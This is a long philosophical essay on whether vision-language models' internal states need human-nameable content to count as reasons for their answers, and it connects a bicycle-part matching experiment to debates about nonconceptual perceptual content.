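# Whether a model's internal representations must be human-nameable to ground its outputs

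## What the question asks: representations, concepts, names and reasons

A neural network computes its outputs from internal states, long lists of numbers that carry information about the input. Many of these states respond to things people have words for, such as a wheel, a colour or a famous face, but others respond to something in the input that no ordinary word fits. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state can give its owner a reason for anything if the owner lacks the concepts to describe what the state represents. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, face a related problem when they try to describe in English what a network is responding to. The shared question is whether an internal state must match a human word or concept before it can be the basis of a model's answer. Much of the disagreement is about what "match", "concept"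 and "basis" mean.

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and answer in text. In a test with two photographs of bicycles, one photograph has a spot tagged "REF" and the other has four spots tagged A, B, C and D. The model has to pick the letter whose spot corresponds to REF. REF might mark a pedal, or it might mark the joint between the head tube, the short tube at the front that holds the fork, and the top tube, which runs back from there towards the saddle. Everyday English has a word for the pedal but not for the joint. The correct output is a single letter in both cases, so if the missing name makes a difference, it must affect how the model gets from the pictures to the letter.

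### From pixels to a letter

A vision encoder cuts each photograph into small, non-overlapping patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. These vectors, called visual tokens, enter a language model along with the question, which the model has also turned into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. All the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at other positions, so the position where the answer will appear can draw on patches from both photographs. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

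In one condition, Shahgir and colleagues began the model's reply with "The correct answer is (" so that it would give the letter immediately, after a single pass through its layers and without writing anything first. In another, they asked it to think step by step, which let it write text between receiving the picture and giving its answer.

Human language shapes this system well before the output. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes one way of training a model on images, in which it learns to tell real picture-caption pairs from mismatched ones. This gives pictures and texts with related content nearby vectors. The language model learned by predicting the next token in enormous quantities of human writing. The training behind a vector for a patch of pedal therefore included many uses of the word "pedal", and presumably far fewer names for the joint.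 Both vectors are still lists of numbers, not words, until the final step.

### Representation, vehicle and content

An internal representation is a pattern of activation inside a model that carries information about something and that later processing can draw on. Usage varies between fields, and *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into three levels. At the most permissive level, any state that statistically depends on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The next level requires information that bears on the system's goals, a format that a later stage could use, or both. Format matters because information can be present but hard to read out, as with the signal leaving the retina, which needs a lot of further processing before it is easy to tell which object is in view. The strictest level requires the system to use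 the state, meaning that the state causally affects later processing, which may not happen even when it holds relevant information in a convenient format.

In the bicycle example, the permissive level requires only that the vectors for the REF patches vary with what is at that spot. The middle level requires that some simple readout could find the matching spot from the vectors, and the strict level requires that the model's letter depend on them. Baker and colleagues don't treat any level as more correct than the others, since the levels serve different kinds of research. Writers on neural networks often want the strict one, though. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "representation" for activations that carry the information, that the model uses, and that can also misrepresent. Its test for use is to remove the information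 from the activations and see whether performance drops. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares its own conditions with three very similar criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. It keeps information and a condition close to use, but does not require the capacity to misrepresent for something to count as a representation.

At any level, a representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. For the bicycle, the vehicle might be a few vectors at a middle layer, and the content might be the joint. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends this distinction to interpretability researchers because their term "feature" blurs it. Well-known papers in the field use "feature" for a curve or a dog's snout in the world, and elsewhere for a neuron or a direction in activation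 space. What a model represents and which part of it does the representing are separate questions that may need different methods.

The vehicle for the pedal is no more wordlike than the vehicle for the joint, so if anything about the joint is unnameable, it is the content.

### Concepts and labels

A concept is a reusable ability to think of something as being of a kind, one that its possessor can combine with other such abilities in judgement and inference. Somebody with the concept of a pedal can recognise pedals on unfamiliar bicycles, and can also think that this pedal is bent or conclude that a bicycle without pedals will be hard work uphill. Reacting reliably to pedals is not enough. (Many philosophers use "concept" for an abstract component of a thought, and speak of mastering or possessing it where the ability is what they mean. Little hangs on this here.)

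The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes a widely held principle, the conceptual constraint, which says that a description of what a person believes or says should use only concepts that person possesses. If someone believes that her car is in the driveway, describing the same situation in the language of particle physics misstates her belief, even if the description is true of the car, because she does not think of it that way. Defenders of nonconceptual content hold that the constraint does not apply to some states, especially perceptual ones.

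A label is a word or phrase that someone assigns to a representation. Labels can be wrong. Shahgir and colleagues translated a model's intermediate state for a patch of a random squiggle into the nearest vocabulary item and got "legs", but the squiggle had no legs. A concept can also exist before any label does, as often happens when a person keeps noticing the same kind of thing but has no word for it yet.

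### Reasons and grounds

"Reason" has at least three meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. A normative reason counts in favour of an act. Even if infidelity could favour murder, Othello has no such reason, because Desdemona is faithful. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on, here her supposed infidelity. An explanatory reason explains why the act took place, here the fact that Othello believes her unfaithful.

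Suppose a model answers "C", and spot C is the same joint as REF. The fact that the two spots are the same part of a bicycle counts in favour of that answer. The likeness between certain vectors explains the answer, because it raised the probability of "C". A nameless vector can explain an output, just as a loose wire can explain a flickering lamp. The harder question is whether the model had a motivating reason, meaning something in light of which it answered, and whether the joint could be that reason without a concept or a name. The encyclopedia's article deals with reasons for action, and an answer to a matching test looks more like a judgement, but the article suggests that a good account of what it is to favour something should cover beliefs as well as acts.

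It also matters whether a reason is a vehicle or a content. In an influential 1963 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson took an agent's reason to be a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief. The encyclopedia describes the view that motivating reasons are mental states as a minority position today, partly because Othello deliberates about Desdemona and what she has done, and hardly ever about his own beliefs. On the more common view, calling an activation pattern "the model's reason" is shorthand at best, and what the pattern represents is a better candidate for the reason.

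"Ground" needs the same care. To ground an output is to be its basis, and that can mean several things:

- A state grounds an output causally if the output depends on it, so that changing the state would change the output.
- It grounds an output rationally if its content is the system's reason for the output.
- Referential grounding is a relation to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it as whatever makes a representation "hook onto" the thing that it is about. They find five uses of "grounding" in the literature, among them the linking of words to sensory representations and the building of common ground in conversation, and argue that the referential one decides whether a model's states mean anything in their own right.

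A state can easily have one of these kinds of grounding without the others. For example, a model might tend to choose option C whatever the pictures show. The state that causes this bias grounds the answer causally, but it refers to no part of a bicycle and provides no reason for the answer. Another model might contain a vector that correctly identifies the joint but that nothing later in the network uses. That vector may have referential grounding, but it doesn't ground any output causally or rationally. The claim that causal grounding requires nameability is an empirical hypothesis about how particular VLMs work, so experiments can test it. Whether rational grounding requires nameability is mainly a philosophical question, which accuracy figures alone will not settle.

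### Four versions of the requirement

A nameability requirement holds that an internal state can ground an output only if what the state represents is nameable. At least four conditions could stand behind that last word:

1. The existing-word version: some word or short phrase already in use fits the thing.
2. The any-description version: some description in human language fits it, however long.
3. The new-word version: a person could learn to recognise the thing and give it a new word.
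4. The own-label version: the system itself can produce a label for it.

Under the existing-word version, the pedal counts as nameable and the joint does not. Shahgir and colleagues sorted the points in their photographs by hand in roughly this way, separating well-known parts such as the seat and the handlebar from places such as the junction between handlebars and stem. Nameability then varies with the speaker, since frame builders may well have a short name for a joint that their customers have never needed to mention. It also changes over time, so anyone who adopts this version has to accept that a new dictionary entry could turn an internal state into a possible ground for the model's outputs while nothing in the network changes.

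If any description counts as a name, the joint between a bicycle's head tube and top tube is nameable, because that phrase describes it. Shahgir and colleagues use a similar phrase to tell readers which point they mean, though the point has no name of its own. If descriptions can be any length, it is hard to find anything that can't be named this way. The same researchers drew meaningless squiggles by having a program choose anchor points at random, often thirty, and run a smooth curve through them. Someone told the coordinates and the rule for fitting the curve could redraw a squiggle, but would be no better at spotting it in a picture.

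The new-word version counts a thing as nameable if people could learn to recognize it and give it a name, even if they can't describe it. People know hundreds of faces that they could not describe well enough for a stranger to find them in a crowd, and someone who saw the same squiggle often enough could presumably learn to pick it out and name it. The any-description version, by contrast, can be satisfied by a list of coordinates that no one could use to recognize the thing. A thing would fail the new-word version if no training could teach people to recognize it, as with a regularity in pixel values too faint for the eye. How demanding this version is depends on whether "could" covers an afternoon's practice, a career in radiology, or the use of instruments.

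The own-label version concerns what the system can output rather than what words humans have. Shahgir and colleagues found that InternVL3.5, a family of VLMs, failed to recognise most of the celebrities in their set of faces. Many people know those celebrities' names, so the faces pass the existing-word version but fail the own-label version for that model. The researchers produced the opposite case by teaching two other models arbitrary names for the squiggles, including ordinary nouns such as "anchor", first names such as "John", and random strings such as "5F1FT3". In its written reasoning, a model trained this way would call one squiggle "a brick" and look for the other brick. It had a label for a shape that no speaker of any language had a word for before the experiment. It is debatable whether the shape now has a human name, since a person chose the label, and whether a string such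 as "5F1FT3" counts as a word.

### Whose concept, and whose word

Whether the system has a concept of a thing is logically independent of whether the human observer has a word for it.

| | The observer has a word | The observer has no word |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has the concept** | A cyclist, or a model if it has the general abilities that a concept takes, recognises pedals and reasons about them | A model sorts its inputs by some regularity that cuts across human categories, and reuses and combines it in many tasks |
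| **The system lacks the concept** | A cell early in the visual system responds to edges; the neuroscientist has the word "edge" | A model receives a random squiggle that it has never seen, and its vectors merely differ from those for other squiggles |

The top right cell is the speculative one. In a blog post on the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't match the way people divide up the world. Such content would be partly or wholly alien, even though the training data came from humans. To have it as a concept, the model would also have to reuse it and combine it with others. The bottom left cell is much more familiar, since scientists routinely describe the early stages of vision in terms that the person seeing has never learned.

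The bicycle joint belongs in the right-hand column for most speakers of English, because they have no everyday word for it. Its row depends on whether a given model can only match it or can also think of it as a part of a certain kind, and we can't tell that from the lack of a word.

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a state whose content goes beyond its bearer's own concepts can give that bearer a reason. Interpretability researchers mostly look for a word that fits a vector they have found. An argument about one question applies to the other only with an extra premise, such as that people have a word for every concept a model has. The two questions can conflict under the conceptual constraint, which limits a description of a system's content to the system's own concepts, regardless of the observer's. An interpretability researcher who labels a vector "pedal" is using her own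 concept, and under the constraint the label correctly describes the model's content only if the model has that concept too.

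## The argument that only conceptual content can give reasons

Someone looks at a cup and comes to believe that it is yellow. If a friend asks why she believes it, she will say that it looks yellow. Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, holds that an answer like this reports more than a cause. The look of the cup did not just set off the belief, as a tap on the knee sets off a kick; it was her reason for it. A long-running argument starts from ordinary exchanges like this one and concludes that the look of the cup must already involve concepts. It has four steps:

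1. A state that gives its bearer a reason for a belief stands in a rational relation to that belief, and not merely a causal one.
2. Only conceptual contents stand in rational relations.
3. So a state that gives its bearer a reason has conceptual content.
4. A bearer can express its conceptual contents in language.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and with step 4 it implies that people could put every reason they have into words of some sort. If the same holds for machines, a model's state for the unnamed bicycle joint could be its reason for answering "C" only if the model could somehow express what the state represents. Philosophers who accept step 3 for perception are called conceptualists, and their opponents nonconceptualists.

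### Where the steps come from

The argument draws heavily on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, whose *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) attacked an assumption he found in Locke, Berkeley and Hume. The three disagreed about how people come to think of general kinds such as colour or triangularity, but they all assumed that merely sensing a fully specific quality, such as a shade of crimson, is enough to make a person aware of it as a sort of thing that can recur. Sellars called this a form of the myth of the given.

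Sellars then considered an alternative, that people become aware of red as a kind by associating the word "red" with a class of similar things. If they must first notice that the things are red, or that they resemble each other, this account still assumes unlearned awareness. So he considered the view he named psychological nominalism, that no such awareness comes first and that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". He thought the simple word-association version of it far too crude, and he did not deny that children have sensations before they have words. Sensations of red may well help cause a child to learn the word "red", but on his view the child is not yet aware of red things as being of a kind.

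The word "red" must also behave logically as a predicate, so saying it whenever something red appears isn't enough. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), built a theory of concepts on this point. A trainer could get a parrot to squawk "red" at red things and nothing else, but the parrot would not know that red things are coloured, or that a thing red all over is not green. For Brandom, having a concept means being able to use it in giving and asking for reasons, which includes knowing what a claim commits one to and what would entitle one to make it. He takes that practice to be linguistic, so in his theory step 4 is close to being part of what "conceptual" means.

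John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) applied Sellars's attack to perception. Sellars had written that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. McDowell worried that if experience is only a causal impact from outside this space, it can excuse a belief but can't justify it. If a tornado drops someone in a place that has banished her, she has an excuse for being there but not a justification. McDowell concluded that the conceptual capacities people use actively when they judge already operate passively when they see.

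Kelly's *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001) reconstructs the reasoning as a transcendental argument, which starts from something we plainly have and asks what must be true for us to have it. The argument is that we have beliefs that answer to experience, and we could not have them unless experience had conceptual content, so experience has conceptual content. Kelly admits that he isn't sure he understands why the second premise should be true. He also notes that it commits its defenders to showing that experience must be conceptual, not just that it is.

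McDowell was addressing a more basic problem than the cup example suggests. In *Experiencing the World*, he explains that his main purpose is to remove a difficulty about how thought can be about reality at all, not to reassure anyone that we have knowledge. In response to criticism from Charles Travis, he later gave up the claim that experience has propositional content, the kind that a "that" clause states, but he still held that experience involves concepts.

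Bill Brewer makes the argument most directly, in a chapter of *Perception and Reason* (1999) titled "Reasons Require Conceptual Contents". He holds that giving a reason means identifying a proposition that could serve as a premise in an inference. The reason must also be a reason from the subject's own point of view, so she must grasp the proposition herself.

### Does rational support need concepts?

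Step 1 is hard to reject outright, because it adds little to what people ordinarily mean by a reason. An opponent can instead deny that perception gives reasons. On a reliabilist theory, for instance, a perceptual belief counts as knowledge if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs, and nothing in the experience has to serve as the believer's reason. The argument then does not apply to perception. Heck recognizes this option but does not take it, because people can reflect on how things look when they decide what to believe, and a bare cause would give them nothing to reflect on.

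Step 2 carries most of the weight. To test it we need a notion of content that doesn't assume concepts from the start, and Crane (1992), in *The nonconceptual content of experience*, provides one. A state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way, so that there is a condition under which it represents the world correctly. Nothing in this definition mentions concepts. Crane's simplest example, which he takes from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, is a tree whose seventy rings carry the information that it is seventy years old. A person who believes that she is seventy needs the concept of a year, but the tree needs no concepts at all. (Some philosophers doubt that tree rings have content in any interesting sense, and Crane does not rest his case on them.)

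A tree has no reasons for anything, so a state needs more than a correctness condition to support a belief. Gareth Evans, whose *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) brought nonconceptual content into the modern debate, proposed what else it needs. Bermúdez and Macpherson (1998), in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, explain his proposal through his example of hearing where a sound comes from. The auditory state gets its spatial content through its links with behaviour, such as turning or moving towards the source, and an organism can have those links without any concept of direction. For Evans, the state becomes a conscious experience only when it also feeds a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. He contrasted this with blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual system do better than chance on matching tasks while insisting that they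 see nothing and are guessing. Evans thus required concepts only in the system that receives the information, not in the information itself. Bermúdez and Macpherson think even this requirement is too strong, since the blindsight cases show only that some perceptual sensitivity is not experience.

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) gave nonconceptual content a more exact form. It describes the basic content of a visual experience, which Peacocke calls scenario content, as a way of filling the space around the perceiver. This content has an origin and axes fixed by reference to the body, such as the centre of the chest and the directions front, left and up. For each point around the origin, given by distance and direction, it specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, colour, texture and so on. An experience is correct if the real space around the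 perceiver is filled in that way. The perceiver doesn't need any of the concepts, such as degrees and distances, that a theorist uses to specify the scenario.

A scenario can bear on a belief because both can be right or wrong about the same scene. If the space in front of someone is filled the way her experience represents it, there is a square tile there, and her belief that there is one is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his later papers, Peacocke also held that having the concept *square* partly consists in being disposed to apply it when things look a certain way, and that this look is nonconceptual. The look is therefore a reason to judge that the thing is square, because a person who did not respond to it would not have the concept.

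Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, argued that McDowell's objection defeats some versions of Evans's idea but not all of them. Beliefs can be rationally related to perceptions even though only the beliefs have conceptual content. The later paper adds a case from outside perception. People find their way about with mental maps, which seem to store information quite differently from a list of beliefs about where things are. A person may know how to get somewhere but be unable to give directions without imagining the walk.

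Suppose her map has a chemist's on a certain corner, and she arrives to find a bank. She puts the bank there and either moves the chemist's or leaves it off. Heck sees no reason to deny that this update is rational, and holds that we can describe it as a change in what she takes her surroundings to be like. Yet the map's content does not behave like the content of a belief. No map is the negation of hers, and no map represents that either hers or her husband's is right. Moving one marker also changes many spatial relations at once, without rewriting any fixed list of sentences. If Heck is right, step 2 is false, because the contents before and after the update are rationally related and neither is conceptual.

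Conceptualists reply that a relation between contents is not enough to give anyone a reason, because an experience might make a belief more probable without the person knowing that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brewer argues that proposals like Peacocke's can't explain how the subject appreciates her experience as a reason without falling into a form of foundationalism, the view that some states justify others without needing justification themselves. If experience has conceptual content, however, having an experience already includes some grasp of what follows from that content and what would count against it.

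This reply has force, but it changes the premise. According to step 2, only conceptual contents can stand in rational relations. The reply grants, at least for the sake of argument, that other contents can stand in relations such as making a belief more probable, but adds the requirement that the bearer be able to treat the experience as a reason. Peacocke can accept this requirement, since his perceiver can ask herself whether the way things look supports her judgement. She needs concepts to ask that question, but it doesn't follow that the way things look to her has conceptual content. *Perceptual reasons* similarly objects in its abstract that an opponent could accept the premises of Brewer's 1999 argument and still reject its conclusion.

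Heck points out that conceptualists can accept nonconceptual content in subpersonal states, which belong to some mechanism in a person and not to the person as a thinker. The standard example is an early stage of vision that registers zero-crossings, a mathematical feature that helps to locate edges. Most people who see have never heard of zero-crossings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that theorists don't credit them with the concept because these representations are cut off from the rest of what the person believes and infers. McDowell's argument concerns only experiences such as the look of a cup, not subpersonal states. Before applying steps 1 to 4 to a vector in the middle of a vision-language model, then, one has to decide whether the vector is more like the look of a cup or more like a registered zero-crossing.

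### More shades than names

The best-known case against conceptualism, the argument from fineness of grain, concerns colour. Evans asked whether we really understand the suggestion that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. A person with normal sight and no training can see the difference between two paint chips in very similar reds, red-27 and red-29. She has the concept *red*, which fits both, but no concept of red-27. Her experience of the first chip is therefore more specific than her concepts can capture, and it does not seem to depend on them. This bears directly on reasons, because she would give the difference between the chips as her reason for saying that they don't match.

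McDowell replies that Evans considered only general concepts, such as those expressed by colour words like "chartreuse", and overlooked demonstrative ones. With the chip in front of her, the woman can think of its colour as *that shade*. The phrase picks out a different shade each time she points at a different chip, so it is as fine-grained as her vision, however few colour words she knows.

McDowell adds that *that shade* is a concept only if the ability behind it lasts at least a short time after the sample has gone, so that the person can use it in thoughts about what she saw. Without this condition, pointing and saying "that" could be too easy a way to have a concept, because a real thought must keep some distance from whatever makes it true. Kelly traces this idea to Wittgenstein's character who says that he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. McDowell's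 example of the ability is someone who remembers the colour of a rose and would like her walls painted that shade. She has the shade itself in mind, not just a description such as "the colour of the rose I saw on Tuesday". Brewer requires much the same ability.

To possess a demonstrative concept of something, a person must be able to recognise it reliably, though not infallibly, when it reappears after an interval, which may be extremely short. Kelly calls this the re-identification condition and supports it with a thought experiment. A man sees a triangle on the left and a square on the right and always says, correctly, that they are different shapes. An examiner then shows him the same triangle ten times and asks each time whether it is the shape that was on the left. He says yes five times and no five times, although nothing has interfered with his sight or memory. Kelly thinks the man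 must lack the concept *that shape*, even though he can see the difference between a triangle and a square.

If so, a perceiver could have two experiences with different contents and fail the condition for having a demonstrative concept of either. The man with the triangle is hypothetical, and Kelly treats whether real experience meets the condition as an empirical question. For colour, there is evidence that it often doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Diana Raffman's 1995 work for the finding that people remember shades less finely than they can tell them apart. Someone can distinguish red-27 from red-29 side by side but be unable to say a moment later which of the two she is looking at. By McDowell's own condition, she saw the difference between the shades without having a concept of either.

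Conceptualists can weaken the condition. Brewer proposed revising it in 2005, and Philippe Chuard considered several versions in 2006 and argued that none is necessary. Kelly accepts the condition on grounds of his own, but he also gives conceptualists some support. While a colour is in view, a person can think that it is darker than a McIntosh apple and lighter than a burgundy wine, so she can already combine *that colour* with other concepts. Kelly doesn't see why McDowell's reasons should require anything more.

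Dropping the memory requirement revives the worry it was meant to answer. If having the concept *that shade* requires only having the shade in view, one may suspect that the experience supplies all the content and the concept just points to it. Heck objected along these lines in 2000, arguing that the experience has to come first because it helps explain how the person can point to the shade in thought. Brewer replies that this mistakes the kind of explanation involved. On his view, having the experience just is entertaining a content that includes *that shade*, so the experience doesn't cause her to have that thought. This position is consistent, but by itself it gives no reason to believe that experience works this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, even if the appeal to demonstratives succeeded completely, it would show only that people have a concept for every shade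 they see. Conceptualism requires the stronger claim that they couldn't see the shade without the concept.

In the bicycle test from the opening section, the REF spot works much like a finger pointing at *that part*. Both photographs are available together, so the test doesn't require the kind of memory that raises a problem for McDowell. It requires more than Kelly does in another respect, because the model has to find the part again on a different object and perhaps from a different angle. A model that reliably passed for unnamed parts would come close to having the recognitional ability that a demonstrative concept requires, though having a concept takes more than recognition.

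### States without concepts and contents of another kind

"Nonconceptual" can describe two easily confused claims, which Heck separated in 2000. According to the state view, a subject can be in a perceptual state without possessing the concepts that specify its content. Her experience may represent a chip as red-27 although she has no concept of red-27. A colour scientist's belief about the chip could still have exactly the same content as the subject's experience, even though only the belief requires the concept. The content view is the stronger claim that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content, perhaps as a map differs from a sentence.

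The argument from fineness of grain supports at most the state view. It starts from the concepts people lack, so it can only show what being in a certain state requires of them. Heck makes this point directly, and the blog post *Yes, We Can* reports the same objection to arguments from animal and infant perception. Crane's definition is also about states, since it concerns whether being in a state entails possessing the concepts that characterise its content.

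The distinction exposes a gap between steps 3 and 4. As Heck observes, McDowell's argument has to target the content view, since it holds that experiences and beliefs must have the same kind of content for one to support the other. Someone who holds only the state view can agree. She can say that an experience has the same kind of content as a belief, and that the subject takes over this content when forming the belief and doesn't need the concept until then. So step 3 establishes only what kind of content a reason-giving state has. Step 4 also requires the bearer to possess the concepts, because she can hardly express the content without them.

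Some philosophers think the kind of content a state has can't be separated from the concepts its bearer has. José Luis Bermúdez argues that the state view must explain why beliefs require concepts and perceptions don't, and that the obvious explanation is that their contents differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Josefa Toribio argues that a description of a state's content should be faithful to how the creature takes the world to be, which depends on its abilities. If so, a creature without the relevant concepts can't be in a state with conceptual content. Both are criticizing the distinction between the state and content views, but a conceptualist can use their point to argue that anything in a state with conceptual content has the relevant concepts.

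The content view needs evidence of its own, and Heck looks for it in the structure of belief and perception. On this account, belief has conceptual content because the ability to think that a laptop is grey consists of two abilities, thinking of the laptop and thinking of a thing as grey. Somebody who can also think that a car is fast can therefore think that the car is grey and that the laptop is fast. Evans called this the generality constraint. Heck suspects that perception doesn't meet it. A viewer might see a grid of a hundred patches in various blues, in which the top left and bottom right patches are the same shade and her vision represents them as the same. She may still be unable to say whether they match. But when she believes that her laptop and her car are both grey, she can find out that she believes the same thing of each just by reflecting. Her perception of the two patches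 therefore doesn't seem to involve a single concept of their shade.

Heck offers this as a suggestion about an empirical question, without claiming to know the psychology. One objection is that Heck confuses the structure of a representation with the structure of what it represents, since a map and a sentence might convey the same fact. Heck answers that the parts of a representation explain behaviour only because of what they contribute to its content, so representations that differ in structure also differ in content. Toribio defends this step in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*. Jerry Fodor had also taken it when he argued that some visual representations are more like pictures than sentences.

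A structural test is attractive for neural networks because its result doesn't depend on whether English has a word for any of the parts of a state. A state passes if its parts can recombine with the parts of other states, and if that fact explains what the system can do.

### From concepts to existing words

Even if steps 1 to 4 are all sound, they do not establish the existing-word version of the nameability requirement. The argument also needs a fifth step, that people already have a word or short phrase for every concept a bearer can express.

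In their opening pages, Bermúdez and Macpherson illustrate the fineness of experience by remarking that people can see more shades of colour than they can name, moving from names to concepts without comment. Their argument about language is more careful. They hold that anyone who has a concept must be able to tell justified inferences involving it from unjustified ones, that this requires being able to offer justifications, and that offering justifications is a linguistic activity. They conclude that creatures without language have no concepts. Whether an unspoken reason can be a reason is a further dispute, but even if their conclusion is true, a creature with concepts would need a language without needing a separate word for each concept.

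Sellars does not support the fifth step, though he may seem the best candidate because he made awareness of kinds a linguistic affair. He anticipated this misreading and warned that he was not equating concepts with words, except in a very stretched sense. He chiefly meant to deny that anyone is aware of a space of kinds and facts before or independently of learning a language. His view requires a person to have a language, but once she has one, she can form concepts that it has no word for yet. Brandom's theory ties concepts to a shared practice of reasoning, and people regularly add new vocabulary to such practices.

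McDowell and Brewer cannot accept the fifth step without losing their answer to Evans, which uses *that shade* to cover colours the perceiver has no name for. If "that shade" counted as a name because it is a short English phrase, then "that part" would name the bicycle joint, and everything visible would have a name. By 2007 McDowell required even less. His paper "What Myth?", quoted in the blog post *categorial unity* (2007), requires only that the content of experience have "the potential to be simply appropriated as" the content of a conceptual capacity. Of the versions set out earlier, this is closest to the new-word version.

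Having a word isn't enough for the relevant ability either. Kelly mentions the familiar case of a man who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, but the man still counts as having the concept because he means by the word whatever doctors mean. A person can't acquire the concept *that shade* by relying on experts in this way, because she has to have seen the shade.

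None of these authors asserts the fifth step, and it would seriously weaken the view they defend. People can tell apart far more shades than any language has names for. If only named contents could give reasons, a woman who can see that two nearly identical reds differ would have no reason to say so.

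## Having a reason, acting for it and being able to state it

A person can have a reason and not act for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone might see two reasons for hoovering early in the morning, that she won't have time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but act on only one of them. Davidson used such cases in his 1963 paper to argue that the reason she acted for must be the one that caused her to act, since she had the other one too. McDowell's argument was about what a state must be like to supply a reason at all. Whether a state supplied the reason for a particular act is a separate question, and parts of it can be tested.

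### Four conditions

An agent acts for a reason, on a fairly standard account, if four things are true:

1. She represents some consideration, such as the lack of time later.
2. That representation produces the act.
3. It produces the act in the right way and not by accident.
4. She would have acted differently if the consideration had been different.

In an essay on mental causation, Brewer assumes something close to the first two. The agent acts because of what she believes or wants, and her believing or wanting it makes the act intelligible as rational. He thinks this is still not enough for her to be acting for that reason.

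The first condition requires a word for the consideration only if representing something requires a word for it. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent must also know that the consideration is true. For example, someone glances at a clock that reads five and leaves for an appointment. It is five, but the clock stopped some time ago. On one view that the encyclopedia reports, the fact that it was five did not guide her, because she didn't know it and was right only by luck. Others think that a fact can guide people who don't strictly know it. This dispute is about knowledge and luck rather than naming, since on both views she could say what time she took it to be.

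The second condition is causal grounding. A nameless state can provide this as well as any other state, unless the system processes information through words.

Davidson illustrated the third condition in 1973 with a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causing, and no solution has won general agreement. Having words for the desire and belief wouldn't solve the problem, since the climber could state both exactly. Hurley observes in *Making sense of animals* that creatures with full conceptual abilities must meet this condition too.

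The fourth condition rules out many accidents, such as the climber's. His nerves might still have loosened his grip if he had needed to tighten it to save himself. There is an exception when the agent has a second reason to do the same thing. If the woman would have hoovered anyway to annoy her neighbour, giving her a free afternoon would change nothing, even if she did it because she lacked time. A fair test therefore holds the agent's other reasons fixed. The test does not require a name for the consideration. In the bicycle test, an experimenter with the pictures and a way of marking them can move the REF spot from the unnamed joint to another unnamed point, marked with a different letter, and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

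Many philosophers would add that the agent must take the consideration to count in favour of the act. The encyclopedia adapts an example from Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on a radio out of a brute disposition, seeing nothing good about doing so. He doesn't seem to be acting for a reason. If "taking" something as a reason means believing that it is one, the agent needs the concept of a reason, and perhaps a language. If the consideration only has to seem to favour the act, much as a stick in water seems bent, the requirement is much weaker. Opponents of the requirement cite animals and young children, who appear to act for reasons without the sophistication to judge that anything is a reason.

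### Animals

Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs on to the oak and paws at the trunk. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson, who retells the story in "Rational Animals" (1982), asks what entitles us to that description. The oak might also be the oldest tree in sight, but we would hesitate to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. To think of it as a tree at all, he argues, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow and burn.

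Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, sets out a further argument that involves language as well as concepts. Any creature with propositional attitudes (states such as hoping or fearing that something is so) has beliefs. A creature with beliefs must have the concept of a belief, and no creature has that concept without language. Davidson thinks a believer has to understand that it could be mistaken. He holds that a creature gets the idea of a mistake only by communicating with another about things they both respond to, which he calls triangulation. If he is right, Malcolm's dog fails the first condition, at least if the representation has to be a belief.

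Roskies objects that no single reading of "concept of belief" makes all the premises true. On a demanding reading, having the concept means being able to attribute false beliefs to others. Children usually pass the standard tests for this at about four. But they already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed" at two or three, so they have beliefs before they have the concept. On some newer tests, infants who can't yet speak show a grasp of false belief. If those tests are sound, the concept doesn't require language.

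On a weaker reading, the creature need only appreciate that the world may differ from how it takes the world to be. Davidson himself offered surprise as the sign of this. Roskies cites Wynn's 1992 experiments, in which infants as young as five months saw one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys and apes also look longer when something violates their expectations.

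Infants' longer looking is weaker evidence than Roskies suggests. Davidson used "surprise" to mean recognizing that one was wrong, and a mismatch between prediction and input might hold an infant's gaze without that recognition. But Davidson would still have to show that the recognition requires language. His triangulation argument doesn't show this because, as Roskies says, two creatures could respond to each other and to a common object without speaking.

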